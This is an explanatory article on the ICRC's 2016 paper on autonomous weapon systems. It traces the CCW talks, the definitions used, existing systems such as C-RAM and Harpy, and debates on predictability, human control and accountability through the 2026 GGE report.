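# The Red Cross's 2016 paper "Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems"

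## The ICRC, the Geneva talks and how the paper came about

On 11 April 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, issued a six-page paper called *Views of the ICRC on autonomous weapon systems*. It wrote the paper for government delegates meeting in Geneva that week to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC (2016) recommended that States work out how much human control over such weapons the law and ethics require, limit autonomy accordingly, and strengthen their own legal checks on new weapons. It did not ask for a treaty, but it said the work might lead to some weapons being regulated or prohibited.

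### The ICRC and the rules it works with

A group of Swiss citizens founded the ICRC in 1863. It is neither a government nor a UN agency, but the Geneva Conventions give it tasks of its own in wartime, such as visiting prisoners of war. Those conventions are at the centre of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Much of the ICRC's work is getting governments to understand and apply this law. A typical example is its *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a booklet edition of the treaty under which the 2016 talks took place, published to help governments ratify and carry out the treaty.

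Three IHL rules on attacks come up constantly in the debate about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so an artillery crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. For example, an army may not bring down an occupied apartment block to destroy one truck parked next to it. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. A commander who can bomb a munitions factory at night, when the workers have gone home, should not do it at noon. All three rules require judgement about the particular situation, which is why people doubt that a machine can apply them.

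Two other provisions matter for the paper. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each State party to check whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon it develops or acquires. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers their case. The ICRC used that wording in the 2016 paper without naming the clause.

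### A convention that works by consensus

The delegates were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983, according to the UN treaty register's entry, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The convention is mostly a framework, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, because States agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon.

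CCW parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. The rule seems to rest more on habit than on text. The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), which govern meetings on the mines protocol, set out no voting procedure and direct the parties to follow "established practice". Consensus gives powerful States a reason to keep taking part. The convention's drafters wrote in its preamble that they hoped "especially the militarily significant States" would join, and by 2016 all five permanent members of the Security Council had joined.

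Ambitious proposals in the CCW tend to fail or be weakened. Wareham (2016) recalls two cases in *Report on Activities*. After the CCW parties adopted a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started separate talks that produced the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to deal with them. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so she had an interest in reminding readers that states could negotiate outside the CCW, but her history is accurate.

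At the Geneva talks, the ICRC can advise but has no part in the consensus, so it cannot block or adopt a text. Rule 48 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) admits its representatives as observers so that the conference can draw on their "relevant expertise". This gives the ICRC a stronger position than non-governmental organisations, which under the next rule may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Its right to speak also depends on States. Varella and Acheson (2023) reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that in November 2023 Russia argued that observers, including the ICRC, should speak only when the meeting was in informal mode.

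The meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 were "informal meetings of experts", the CCW's lightest form of work. States authorised them to discuss emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the CCW's name for the subject, but not to negotiate, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) noted when the second meeting opened. The chair wrote up the discussion on his own responsibility, and no government had to endorse his report. The CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject only in December 2016. Such a group is a formal body with a mandate to work towards recommendations. The UN translates its key documents into all the official languages, and delegates expect it to produce results. Its mandate may still go no further than exploring options, and drafting a protocol would require a mandate to negotiate one.

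### From March 2014 to Versoix

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons quickly. Human Rights Watch published a long report on them in November 2012, and in May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject at the Human Rights Council. On 15 November 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold a four-day meeting the following spring. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, stresses that this agreement was uncertain because any one party could have blocked it.

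The ICRC held an expert meeting on 26–28 March 2014, before the Geneva talks began. Representatives of 21 States and 13 independent experts discussed the technical, military, legal and humanitarian questions. They heard that some weapons already in use could select and attack targets on their own, within tight limits on task, target and setting. They also recognised how hard it would be to program a machine to make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. Some thought existing law was enough, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new legal rule requiring "meaningful human control".

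Seven weeks later the ICRC took these points to the first CCW meeting. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the text of its statement there, is dated 13 May and gives the meeting's dates as 13–16 May 2014. (A later ICRC report mistakenly puts the meeting in April 2014.) The ICRC warned delegates that its highlights from March did not represent a convergence of views, and then asked them six questions: how wide the discussion should be, what meaningful human control is, what could be learned from existing weapons, what growing autonomy means for compliance with IHL, whether such weapons are necessary if people could do the same job by remote control, and whether they are morally acceptable. The ICRC took up five of these in the 2016 paper, but replaced the question about necessity with a list of the military reasons for wanting more autonomy.

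The May 2014 meeting was exploratory. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) called it the "very first step" by States and organisations to examine the subject. By Wareham's count, 86 governments sent delegates. The sessions covered technology, ethics, law and military operations. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether anyone should build such weapons. Arkin argued that well-designed machines might spare civilians whom human soldiers would kill. Five States called for a ban, and most States that spoke stressed human control over targeting and attack.

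That emphasis carried over to the second meeting, held on 13–17 April 2015 and chaired by Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counted 88 countries (the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 90) and found wide agreement that control mattered but no consensus on how to secure it. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC was still cautious about its own position, saying that it was "not at this time" calling for a ban or a moratorium and that its thinking "continues to evolve". But it told States that their next step was to agree on a framework for deciding what makes human control meaningful or adequate. According to the campaign, the ICRC added in its closing statement that national legal reviews could not replace international work on limits. The ICRC was therefore already making the main argument of its 2016 paper a year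 earlier.

In November 2015, the CCW parties agreed to hold a third meeting of experts. Its mandate, which UNODA reproduces, allowed the experts for the first time to agree, by consensus, on recommendations for the Review Conference of December 2016. The ICRC prepared for the expert meeting by holding a second meeting of its own.

The meeting took place on 15–16 March 2016 at a hotel in Versoix, just outside Geneva. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of the meeting, lists 20 States and 14 experts in robotics, law, policy and ethics. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea, Japan and Germany all sent officials. These are among the countries whose consent any CCW agreement would most need. Several sent people from their defence ministries. A Chinese colonel, Zhang Xinli, spoke on legal issues, and Brian Hall of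 the US Joint Staff explained a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Biontino, who would chair the CCW meeting four weeks later, was in the German delegation.

The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. As a result, participants probably spoke more frankly, but outsiders cannot tell whether an objection that the ICRC's summary attributes to "one participant" came from a State that makes such weapons.

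There were six sessions:

1. the characteristics of autonomous weapon systems;
2. autonomy in existing weapons;
3. emerging technology and future weapons;
4. the legal and ethical implications of increasing autonomy;
5. human control;
6. ways of addressing the challenges.

The second took up most of the first day. Participants discussed existing weapons in four blocks: missile and rocket defences; vehicle-protection systems and "sentry" guns; missiles and loitering munitions (which circle over an area looking for a target); and torpedoes. The ICRC had said in 2015 that too much attention to the far future would lead people to neglect existing weapons, and it planned the programme accordingly.

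### The paper and the April 2016 meeting

After a short introduction, the paper has six numbered parts, which follow the order of the six sessions at Versoix: definitions, existing weapons, emerging technology, legal and ethical implications, human control and the way forward. Some passages, such as the one on the stages at which people can control a weapon, appear almost word for word in the background paper for Versoix, at least in the edited version that the ICRC printed later. The April paper is best read as the ICRC's own short summary of that work, written in time for the CCW talks. Wareham records that it was the first working paper the ICRC had submitted to these talks; Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland also submitted papers.

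The ICRC presented the paper as a contribution to a continuing discussion and opened it with the caution that views on the subject, including its own, "continue to evolve". The paper is neither binding nor a formal legal opinion.

The paper is also easy to confuse with two other ICRC texts of the same year. One is the shorter accompanying oral statement, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016), which refers delegates to the paper for detail. The ICRC dated both the paper and the statement 11 April, but UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), a log of the recordings, shows that the ICRC began speaking at 10.28 on 12 April and spoke for about six and a half minutes. The organisers had postponed some general statements by a day to suit the travel plans of invited experts. In the statement, the ICRC urged States to agree at the December Review Conference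 that future work should focus on where the limits on autonomy lie, a request that does not appear in the paper.

The other text is the Versoix report, published in August 2016 and more than ninety pages long. It contains the ICRC's summary of the discussion, the background paper, and write-ups of thirteen presentations for which the speakers alone are responsible. Much of it is the opinion of participants at Versoix, so the short paper is the one to cite for the ICRC's own position in April 2016.

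The CCW meeting ran from 11 to 15 April. Wareham counted 94 countries, 82 of them parties to the convention, a high turnout for an informal meeting. According to UNODA's programme (2016), the meeting began with a general debate and a survey of civilian and military autonomous technology. It covered working definitions on Tuesday, IHL and legal reviews on Wednesday, human rights and ethics on Thursday morning, and security for the rest of the meeting, including the risk that such weapons would spread to armed groups. Seven of the 34 experts who presented had also spoken at Versoix, among them Gilles Giacca, an ICRC lawyer who opened the panel on legal reviews.

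Two people who attended the week's talks wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that the main issues were definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews. An observer had picked out the same four after the first meeting in 2014. Definitions took up the most time, and much of the argument was about whether States should try to define autonomy at all.

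## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC (2016) defines an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". These functions are selecting and attacking targets, and a weapon qualifies if it can do both "without human intervention". The ICRC had already tried out this definition at Versoix before bringing it to the April 2016 debate over definitions.

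### What the definition takes in

The ICRC defines "select" and "attack" broadly. Selecting covers searching for or detecting a target, identifying it, tracking it and picking it out. Attacking covers any use of force, whether it neutralises, damages or destroys the target. A weapon that selects and attacks only rockets on its own therefore meets the definition, as does one that targets people.

The ICRC used "without human intervention" to mean that, after activation, the weapon's sensors and software determine what it will hit, and it can fire without further human action. People still program the weapon and switch it on. Supervised weapons can meet the definition, since the ICRC counted several systems whose operators monitor them and can shut them down. An armed drone that flies itself to a town but fires only when its pilot presses a button does not meet the definition.

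The definition therefore depends on what a person still has to do, not on how intelligent the machine is. The ICRC pointed out that machines already make decisions that people delegate to them through programming, without being conscious or having anything like human intelligence. At Versoix, the ICRC said it did not distinguish between "highly automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons because both raise the same questions: whether the weapon can attack within the rules of IHL, whether anyone can be held responsible if it does not, and whether it is ethically acceptable for it to choose targets at all.

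All three speakers in the opening session at Versoix agreed that there is no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency noted in his write-up that the aerial torpedoes of the First World War already flew with no human control after launch. Another speaker, in the last session, defended the distinction, arguing that an automated weapon follows preset rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one chooses among several courses of action, so people can predict its overall operation but perhaps not each act. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it depends on the weapon's surroundings as well as its software. For example, a landmine follows a very simple preset rule, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it.

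### Weapons already in use

The Versoix report gives the most detail on the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which defends military bases against incoming fire. According to the speaker who presented it, it works like this:

1. The system's computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.
2. From these it works out "engagement zones", the areas in which it will fire once active.
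3. A commander decides whether the situation calls for activating it.
4. Once active, it detects an incoming round, tracks it, selects it as a target and fires.
5. Bullets that miss destroy themselves, to reduce the danger to civilians and others.
6. The commander oversees the system throughout and can deactivate it at any time.

The speaker concluded that the commander keeps the decision to attack, whereas under the ICRC's definition the machine carries out the attack. The two descriptions differ over whether "attack" means activating the system or firing the shot. When participants asked if anyone could realistically intervene at such speed, a speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods, which does not really answer the question. The speaker added that the system had no reported "collateral-damage" incidents in 11 years. That is impressive if accurate, but the Versoix report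 gives no data to support it.

Other missile defences have had accidents. One speaker said that Iron Dome, Israel's short-range rocket defence, had a success rate of almost 90% but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Another said that the Patriot system had apparently hit its own side twice in 13 engagements. The ICRC thinks people can control such weapons because each does one job, aims mainly at objects, works in a confined area for a limited time, and can be switched off.

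Trophy, a vehicle protection system, does a similar job for a single tank. The crew usually switch it on for the length of a journey. Its radar detects incoming rockets and missiles, its computer calculates whether each would hit the vehicle, and the system fires small metal balls at those that would. Since it fires only at something already flying towards the vehicle, the crew know roughly what it will attack and where, though not when.

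Offensive weapons do more without human direction. With some missiles, people choose an area and a type of target. The missile flies there and finds a particular object to hit by comparing its sensor data with stored signatures, such as the radar pattern of a class of ship. The area and the signatures limit what it can strike. Torpedoes vary more in how much control people keep after launch. The Sea Hake trails a cable through which its operator can redirect it. The MU90 finds and attacks a submarine by itself, and it is programmed not to operate above a set depth.

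Loitering munitions have more freedom because they can search a wide area for a long time. Two models discussed at Versoix, the TARES and the Hero 30, needed a person to select and attack the target, but the Israeli-made Harpy does not. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Its users can launch it without knowing where any target is. It circles until it detects radar emissions, checks them against a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. The users choose the search area and the kind of target, but not which radar it will destroy.

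An encapsulated torpedo, such as the Mark 60 CAPTOR, waits on the seabed and launches when it detects a submarine whose signature matches one loaded in advance. Nobody can contact the weapon once it is laid, so what it attacks depends almost entirely on the location and signatures the navy chose. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until the battery runs out. A speaker at Versoix was confident that acoustic signatures could be used to distinguish warships from civilian vessels, but a participant warned that the number of civilian objects at sea is growing.

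Sentry guns are a borderline case. Sentry Tech, an automated gun mounted on a pillbox, uses sensors to detect and identify people, but an operator decides whether to shoot and fires by remote control. A participant said that South Korea's sentry guns also needed a person to launch an attack. The ICRC wrote that the guns in use "apparently" remained under remote control. Whether they meet the definition depends on how one reads "can", because a gun with an automatic mode that nobody uses can still select and attack targets by itself. The ICRC did not settle this in 2016, but its later wording covers weapons that have such a mode, even if it is not used.

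### Is the definition too broad?

The ICRC wanted a definition that covered existing weapons such as C-RAM so that it could learn from them. If States could say what makes C-RAM acceptable, they would have some idea of what to require of later weapons. Some participants at the Versoix meeting objected that a definition covering weapons that States consider lawful was too broad, especially for regulation. One said that States would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules.

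At the CCW meeting a month later, many delegations said that LAWS did not yet exist, although by the ICRC's definition autonomous weapons had existed for decades. The disagreement was partly about words, since these delegations had in mind machines more independent than any in service. But it also mattered in practice, because a discussion limited to future machines would have had little evidence to draw on and would have excluded the Harpy.

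The ICRC replied that it was not using the definition to develop new law or to establish a prohibition. This answers the worry that a government accepting the definition would be agreeing to give up its missile defences, but not the point about regulation, because rules need a scope and a definition adopted for discussion can easily become that scope. This more or less happened when the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a similarly broad wording the "foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged States not to narrow it.

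Rules can have a broad scope and still treat weapons differently. The ICRC now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such rules, C-RAM could stay in service within limits like those it already has. But the critics were right that once restrictions depend on a definition, States have a reason to dispute which weapons it covers.

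### The ICRC's wording in 2025

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) keeps the core of the definition but replaces "attack" with "engage", meaning to apply force. It also adds an account of how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or sound. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a generalized "target profile", for example the shape, speed and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user has therefore chosen a description of a target, and the weapon will strike whatever fits it, which could be a civilian lorry if its readings are close enough.

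This account makes it easier to tell what counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC now explicitly includes mines, which it calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and did not list among its examples in the 2016 paper. It excludes software that only helps people decide what to attack, and weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to a target already defined. It also says that an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence.

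The ICRC found that armed forces still mostly kept to the limits it had described in 2016. Apart from mines, they generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly where no civilians were present, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The ICRC warned that swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a widening range of targets could weaken these limits.

### The States' version: paragraph 25

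States took longer to find a wording. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts worked on a "characterization" of LAWS from 2024 to 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, dropped the word "identify" from the wording in May 2025 and restored it that December. Between those two changes, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed what counts as LAWS among the main disagreements.

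The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) put his June 2026 text into the draft report of 7 July, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Sari (2026) quotes paragraph 25 as worded in that draft. The GGE changed the paragraph before adopting the report by consensus on 4 September. Another 2026 piece by Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* on EJIL: Talk!, gives the final wording.

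| | ICRC, April 2016 | GGE draft, July 2026 | GGE report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "any weapon system" | "one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" | "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Ability | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Finding a target | "select", which includes identifying | "identify, select" | "identifying, selecting" |
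| Using force | "attack", which includes damaging objects | "engage" | "engaging", with the addition "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The person's part | "without human intervention" | "without intervention by a human operating the system" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The ICRC left "weapon system" undefined, while the GGE tried to deal with networks in which one device spots a target and another fires. Sari thinks the GGE's newer phrase, "operating together", is looser than its earlier one, "functionally integrated". The earlier phrase left out equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station supplying data to a missile battery that can fire without it. He argues that under the newer phrase, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack. The chair said the two phrases mean the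 same thing.

Listing "identify" separately from "select" could create a loophole. If a weapon must do both by itself to count as autonomous, a government could give a person a token part in identification and say that the weapon is not autonomous. Sari recommended using two verbs, with selection understood to include identification, as in the ICRC's 2016 definition.

The words on loss of life depart most obviously from the ICRC's text. At Versoix, a participant had already argued that weapons aimed at objects were not "lethal". In the GGE's debate of 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, South Korea proposed mentioning lethal force in the opening sentence, while Panama objected that IHL also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. The compromise is less narrow than it looks, because the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had already provided that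 a system still counts when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that a system's capability matters and its purpose or primary function does not. On that reading, C-RAM probably still counts, since a gun that can destroy a rocket can kill a person, but a government that wanted to exempt it could cite the words on loss of life.

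The GGE narrowed the ICRC's definition most clearly in the exclusions attached to paragraph 25. A weapon counts even if people have set the characteristics of its targets in advance, but not if they have themselves determined the target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. Ireland called this a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. If a commander identifies a tank column and fires a missile that itself picks which tank to hit, the missile meets the ICRC's 2016 definition but is apparently not a LAWS on the chair's reading of paragraph 25.

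## Predictability, human control and responsibility

The ICRC's definition covers weapons that States accept, such as C-RAM, along with weapons that may never be lawful, so the ICRC needed some other way to tell them apart. In 2016 it relied on predictability. The ICRC's argument goes like this:

1. A weapon's technical characteristics, together with the limits on its use, determine how well people can foresee its effects.
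2. Commanders have to foresee those effects in order to obey IHL. They cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain, for example, without some idea of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby.
3. Using a weapon with wholly or partly unpredictable effects therefore creates a "significant risk" of breaking the law.
4. If the risk is too high, commanders should not use the weapon, or armed forces may have to limit or remove its autonomy.

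In the ICRC's view, the rules of IHL bind the people who fight, and those people cannot transfer their obligations to a machine. This argument does not depend on whether a machine could apply IHL by itself.

### Eight factors and two cases

The ICRC named eight factors that affect whether people can use an autonomous weapon lawfully:

- the task it carries out;
- the type of target it attacks;
- the environment it operates in;
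- its movement in space;
- how long it operates;
- its adaptability, meaning its ability to adjust to its surroundings, determine its own functions or set its own goals;
- its reliability, including its vulnerability to malfunction and hacking;
- the potential for people to supervise it and switch it off.

An operator who can switch off an autonomous weapon can limit the damage when it does something unexpected, but cannot foresee its behaviour any better. The ICRC therefore described human intervention as a way to mitigate risk.

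The list leaves out the type of force, which the ICRC had included in its background paper for Versoix. This is a pity, because a weapon that drops a large bomb on the wrong vehicle does more harm than one that fires a few bullets at it, even if both are equally bad at choosing targets.

The ICRC then compared two kinds of weapon. In the table, an asterisk marks an entry that is missing from its comparison.

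| Factor | Stationary, single-task defence | Mobile, multi-task system |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One | Several |
| Target | A limited type | Different types |
| Environment | Simple, uncluttered | Complex, cluttered |
| Movement | None | Over a wide area |
| Duration | Limited | Long |
| Adaptability | Probably little* | Possibly adaptable |
| Reliability | Not given* | Not given* |
| Supervision | Operator can switch it off* | Not given* |
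| ICRC's conclusion | Predictability may be acceptable | Conclusion "may be very different" |

The entry on switching off the defensive weapon comes from the ICRC's account of existing missile defences. The entry on the weapon's adaptability is an inference from its having only one task.

Since the two weapons differ in almost every respect, the comparison helps only with easy cases. The Harpy has one task and one type of target, like the first weapon, but it searches a wide area for a long time, like the second. The ICRC did not say how to weigh these factors against each other, and it set no thresholds. A government could not settle the case by calling the weapon defensive, because the ICRC pointed out that IHL treats defensive and offensive attacks alike.

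### Why some weapons are harder to predict

The ICRC expected three developments to make weapons less predictable: more mobility, more adaptability, and swarms of weapons that organise themselves.

A mobile weapon operates in more varied surroundings, and its users know less about where it will attack. According to Martin Hagström's paper for Versoix, engineers design every autonomous system around a model of its environment. An autopilot copes with gusts of wind because its designers included gusts in the model, but nobody can foresee how it will respond to something they left out. The further a weapon travels, the more likely it is to encounter something missing from its model.

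Even a weapon that works as designed can pick out the wrong targets in cluttered surroundings. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gave the example of software that detects a cat in 99% of the pictures that contain one, and also in 2% of those that do not. Suppose a weapon recognised tanks equally well and searched an area with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles. It would pick out about 10 tanks and mistake about 20 other vehicles for tanks. In a desert that contained only tanks, the same weapon could not make this mistake.

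The ICRC wrote that adaptable weapons, those that set their own goals or learn, "would by their nature be unpredictable". This is a little too strong. Righetti stressed that a machine never does anything outside its programming, even when it learns, and that engineers can quantify some of the uncertainty. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College argued that only the functions that affect compliance with IHL need to be predictable, so a weapon might learn to navigate but not to choose new kinds of target. But those functions are not always easy to separate from the others. One speaker at Versoix imagined a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom over its route. Such a robot could harm civilians by driving through a village on the way.

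In a swarm, each weapon also reacts to the others, so designers have to consider many more situations. Swarms had no real-world applications in 2016, according to a speaker at Versoix.

All this weakens testing, because testers can only try a sample of the situations a weapon might meet. Righetti noted that a driverless car that has covered thousands of miles safely will probably keep working well, but nobody can guarantee it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, made a related point to the CCW experts that April in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), drawing on the computer scientist David Parnas. Simulations can show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification suits the conditions the system will face. Finding that out takes repeated trials in realistic conditions, which for a weapon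 means conditions close to war, against opponents trying to defeat its designers' assumptions.

Suchman also argued that nobody can turn the rule of distinction into code, because IHL essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. That claim is weaker now that AI models can interpret much more of a scene than they could in 2016, but her point about testing still holds.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) made the vocabulary more exact. Reliability is how often a system fails, and predictability is how well people can foresee its performance in a particular circumstance. A landmine, for example, can be highly reliable and still unpredictable. The ICRC also distinguished between knowing what outcome a system will produce and knowing the process that produces it. Every autonomous system's outcomes are somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings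 trigger it. Machine learning often makes the process unpredictable too.

### Control at three stages

According to the ICRC, people can control an autonomous weapon at three stages: when they develop and program it, when a commander decides to activate it, and while it is operating. They can control a weapon like the Harpy only at the first two stages. The ICRC asked whether control over development and activation could make up for little or no control during operation, but did not answer the question.

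The ICRC had been less neutral in the background paper for Versoix, where it expressed "serious doubts" that anyone could develop and use such weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The April paper does not contain that sentence, but the ICRC repeated the doubt in 2019. It added that supervision during operation is not a complete solution, because operators need to understand the situation, have time to act and have a working means of intervening, and even then they may trust the machine too much.

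In 2016 the ICRC also listed five elements that people had suggested for defining human control:

- the weapon's predictability in its intended or expected circumstances of use;
- its reliability in those circumstances;
- human intervention during its development, deployment and use;
- knowledge and accurate information about the weapon and the context of its use;
- accountability afterwards.

The ICRC did not say how much of each is enough, so the list is more useful as a set of topics to discuss than as a test. Accountability is an odd item on it because it gives no control over a weapon already in the air, although commanders who expect to answer for a strike may be more careful about launching it.

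The ICRC did not choose between "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" control in the April 2016 paper. It has since become more willing to use "meaningful", and on 18 November 2026 it urged States to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

### Control over each attack or over the whole process?

Two speakers at Versoix offered different ways to answer the ICRC's open question. Richard Moyes of Article 36, the non-governmental organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", started from the premises that almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them is not really in control either.

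Moyes then discussed the word "attack". IHL requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, judge the expected harm and call the attack off if necessary. They must do this for a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. He concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

Moyes accepted that an attack may include several strikes, but it must have some limits in space and time. Otherwise, a commander could approve a whole campaign as one "attack" because its overall results looked acceptable, even if many of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. He gave the example of a weapon that hits each vehicle in a group. This may be reasonable if the vehicles are in a small area that the commander knows, but less so as they spread out over less familiar ground. Moyes admitted that existing law does not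 specify where those limits lie.

Merel Ekelhof of VU University Amsterdam looked at how armed forces plan attacks. NATO's targeting process has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives.
2. Staff develop and check targets.
3. They analyse the available weapons and methods.
4. They match these to the targets.
5. A unit plans the mission in detail and uses force.
6. Staff assess the results.

The Harpy selects and attacks a radar by itself only in the fifth phase. By then, people have chosen the goals, gathered intelligence and set the search area. Ekelhof therefore thought people could remain in control even though they could not intervene after launch. She warned this might change if machines began drawing up their own objectives and target lists.

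Ekelhof is right that looking only at the last few seconds misses much of the control people have. But planning protects civilians only while the facts behind it remain true. If a family parks beside the radar an hour after launch, six phases of careful work will not protect them. Moyes's limits on space and time address this by restricting how much can change before the weapon strikes. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since Ekelhof shows where people exercise control and Moyes gives a reason why that control does not last.

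### The ethical question

The ICRC treated ethics as separate from law. It asked whether the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience would let machines make "life-and-death decisions" without human involvement, even if people could use an autonomous weapon in full compliance with IHL. The ICRC reported a "sense of deep discomfort" with any weapon that puts the use of force beyond human control. It then asked whether it is enough for a person to program a weapon and decide to deploy it, or whether someone must also judge each attack. It also asked what difference a human target makes. It did not answer any of these questions.

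The ICRC went further in its oral statement than in the paper, where it had said only that unpredictable weapons raise "serious questions" about control. In the statement, it said that a loss of predictability "may point to the loss of human control", with machine processes replacing human decisions. It also said that, whether or not autonomous weapons are lawful, humanity "may very well insist" that people keep making the decisions to kill or destroy.

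Discomfort alone is a weak argument, since people can get used to things. The better argument is that someone should take responsibility for each decision to kill, and a machine cannot. But if Ronald Arkin was right that well-designed machines might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill, insisting on human decisions could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's paper does not discuss this trade-off.

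### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Unpredictable weapons also make it harder to convict anyone of a war crime, because a conviction generally requires knowledge or intent. Programmers may not know where armed forces will use their weapon years later, and the commander who activates it does not choose the particular people it hits. Even so, the ICRC concluded that there "might not be an accountability gap" as long as a human who could be held responsible takes part in the decision to deploy the weapon.

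A programmer who deliberately programs a weapon to commit war crimes is clearly guilty, as is a commander who sends an anti-personnel weapon into a populated area knowing that it cannot tell civilians from combatants. For harder cases, the ICRC said that a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon with unpredictable effects may be criminally responsible for the violations that follow, if the decision was reckless in the circumstances.

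Paola Gaeta, a law professor at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, examined this more closely in her paper for the Versoix meeting. She began with a program that Swiss artists had given money to spend on the darknet. Its purchases included ten Ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. Criminal law cannot punish the program, so the people who might be held responsible are the programmer and the user.

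In war, the commander is usually the person closest to the attack, and whether a court can convict the commander depends largely on which law it applies. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, Gaeta argued, prosecutors must show that the commander intended the violation or was certain it would happen. Additional Protocol I has a lower standard. It requires States to punish "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include accepting the risk of such a result. This is close to what the ICRC calls recklessness. National courts could therefore convict some commanders whom the International Criminal Court could not.

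States are easier to hold responsible than individuals, because no one's state of mind has to be proved. If a State's forces break IHL with an autonomous weapon, the State must make full reparation, including compensation for victims. According to Gaeta, an ordinary malfunction would not excuse the State. It would have to prove that something completely unexpected happened, against which it could not have taken reasonable precautions. The ICRC added that a State would be responsible for using a weapon it had not adequately tested or reviewed.

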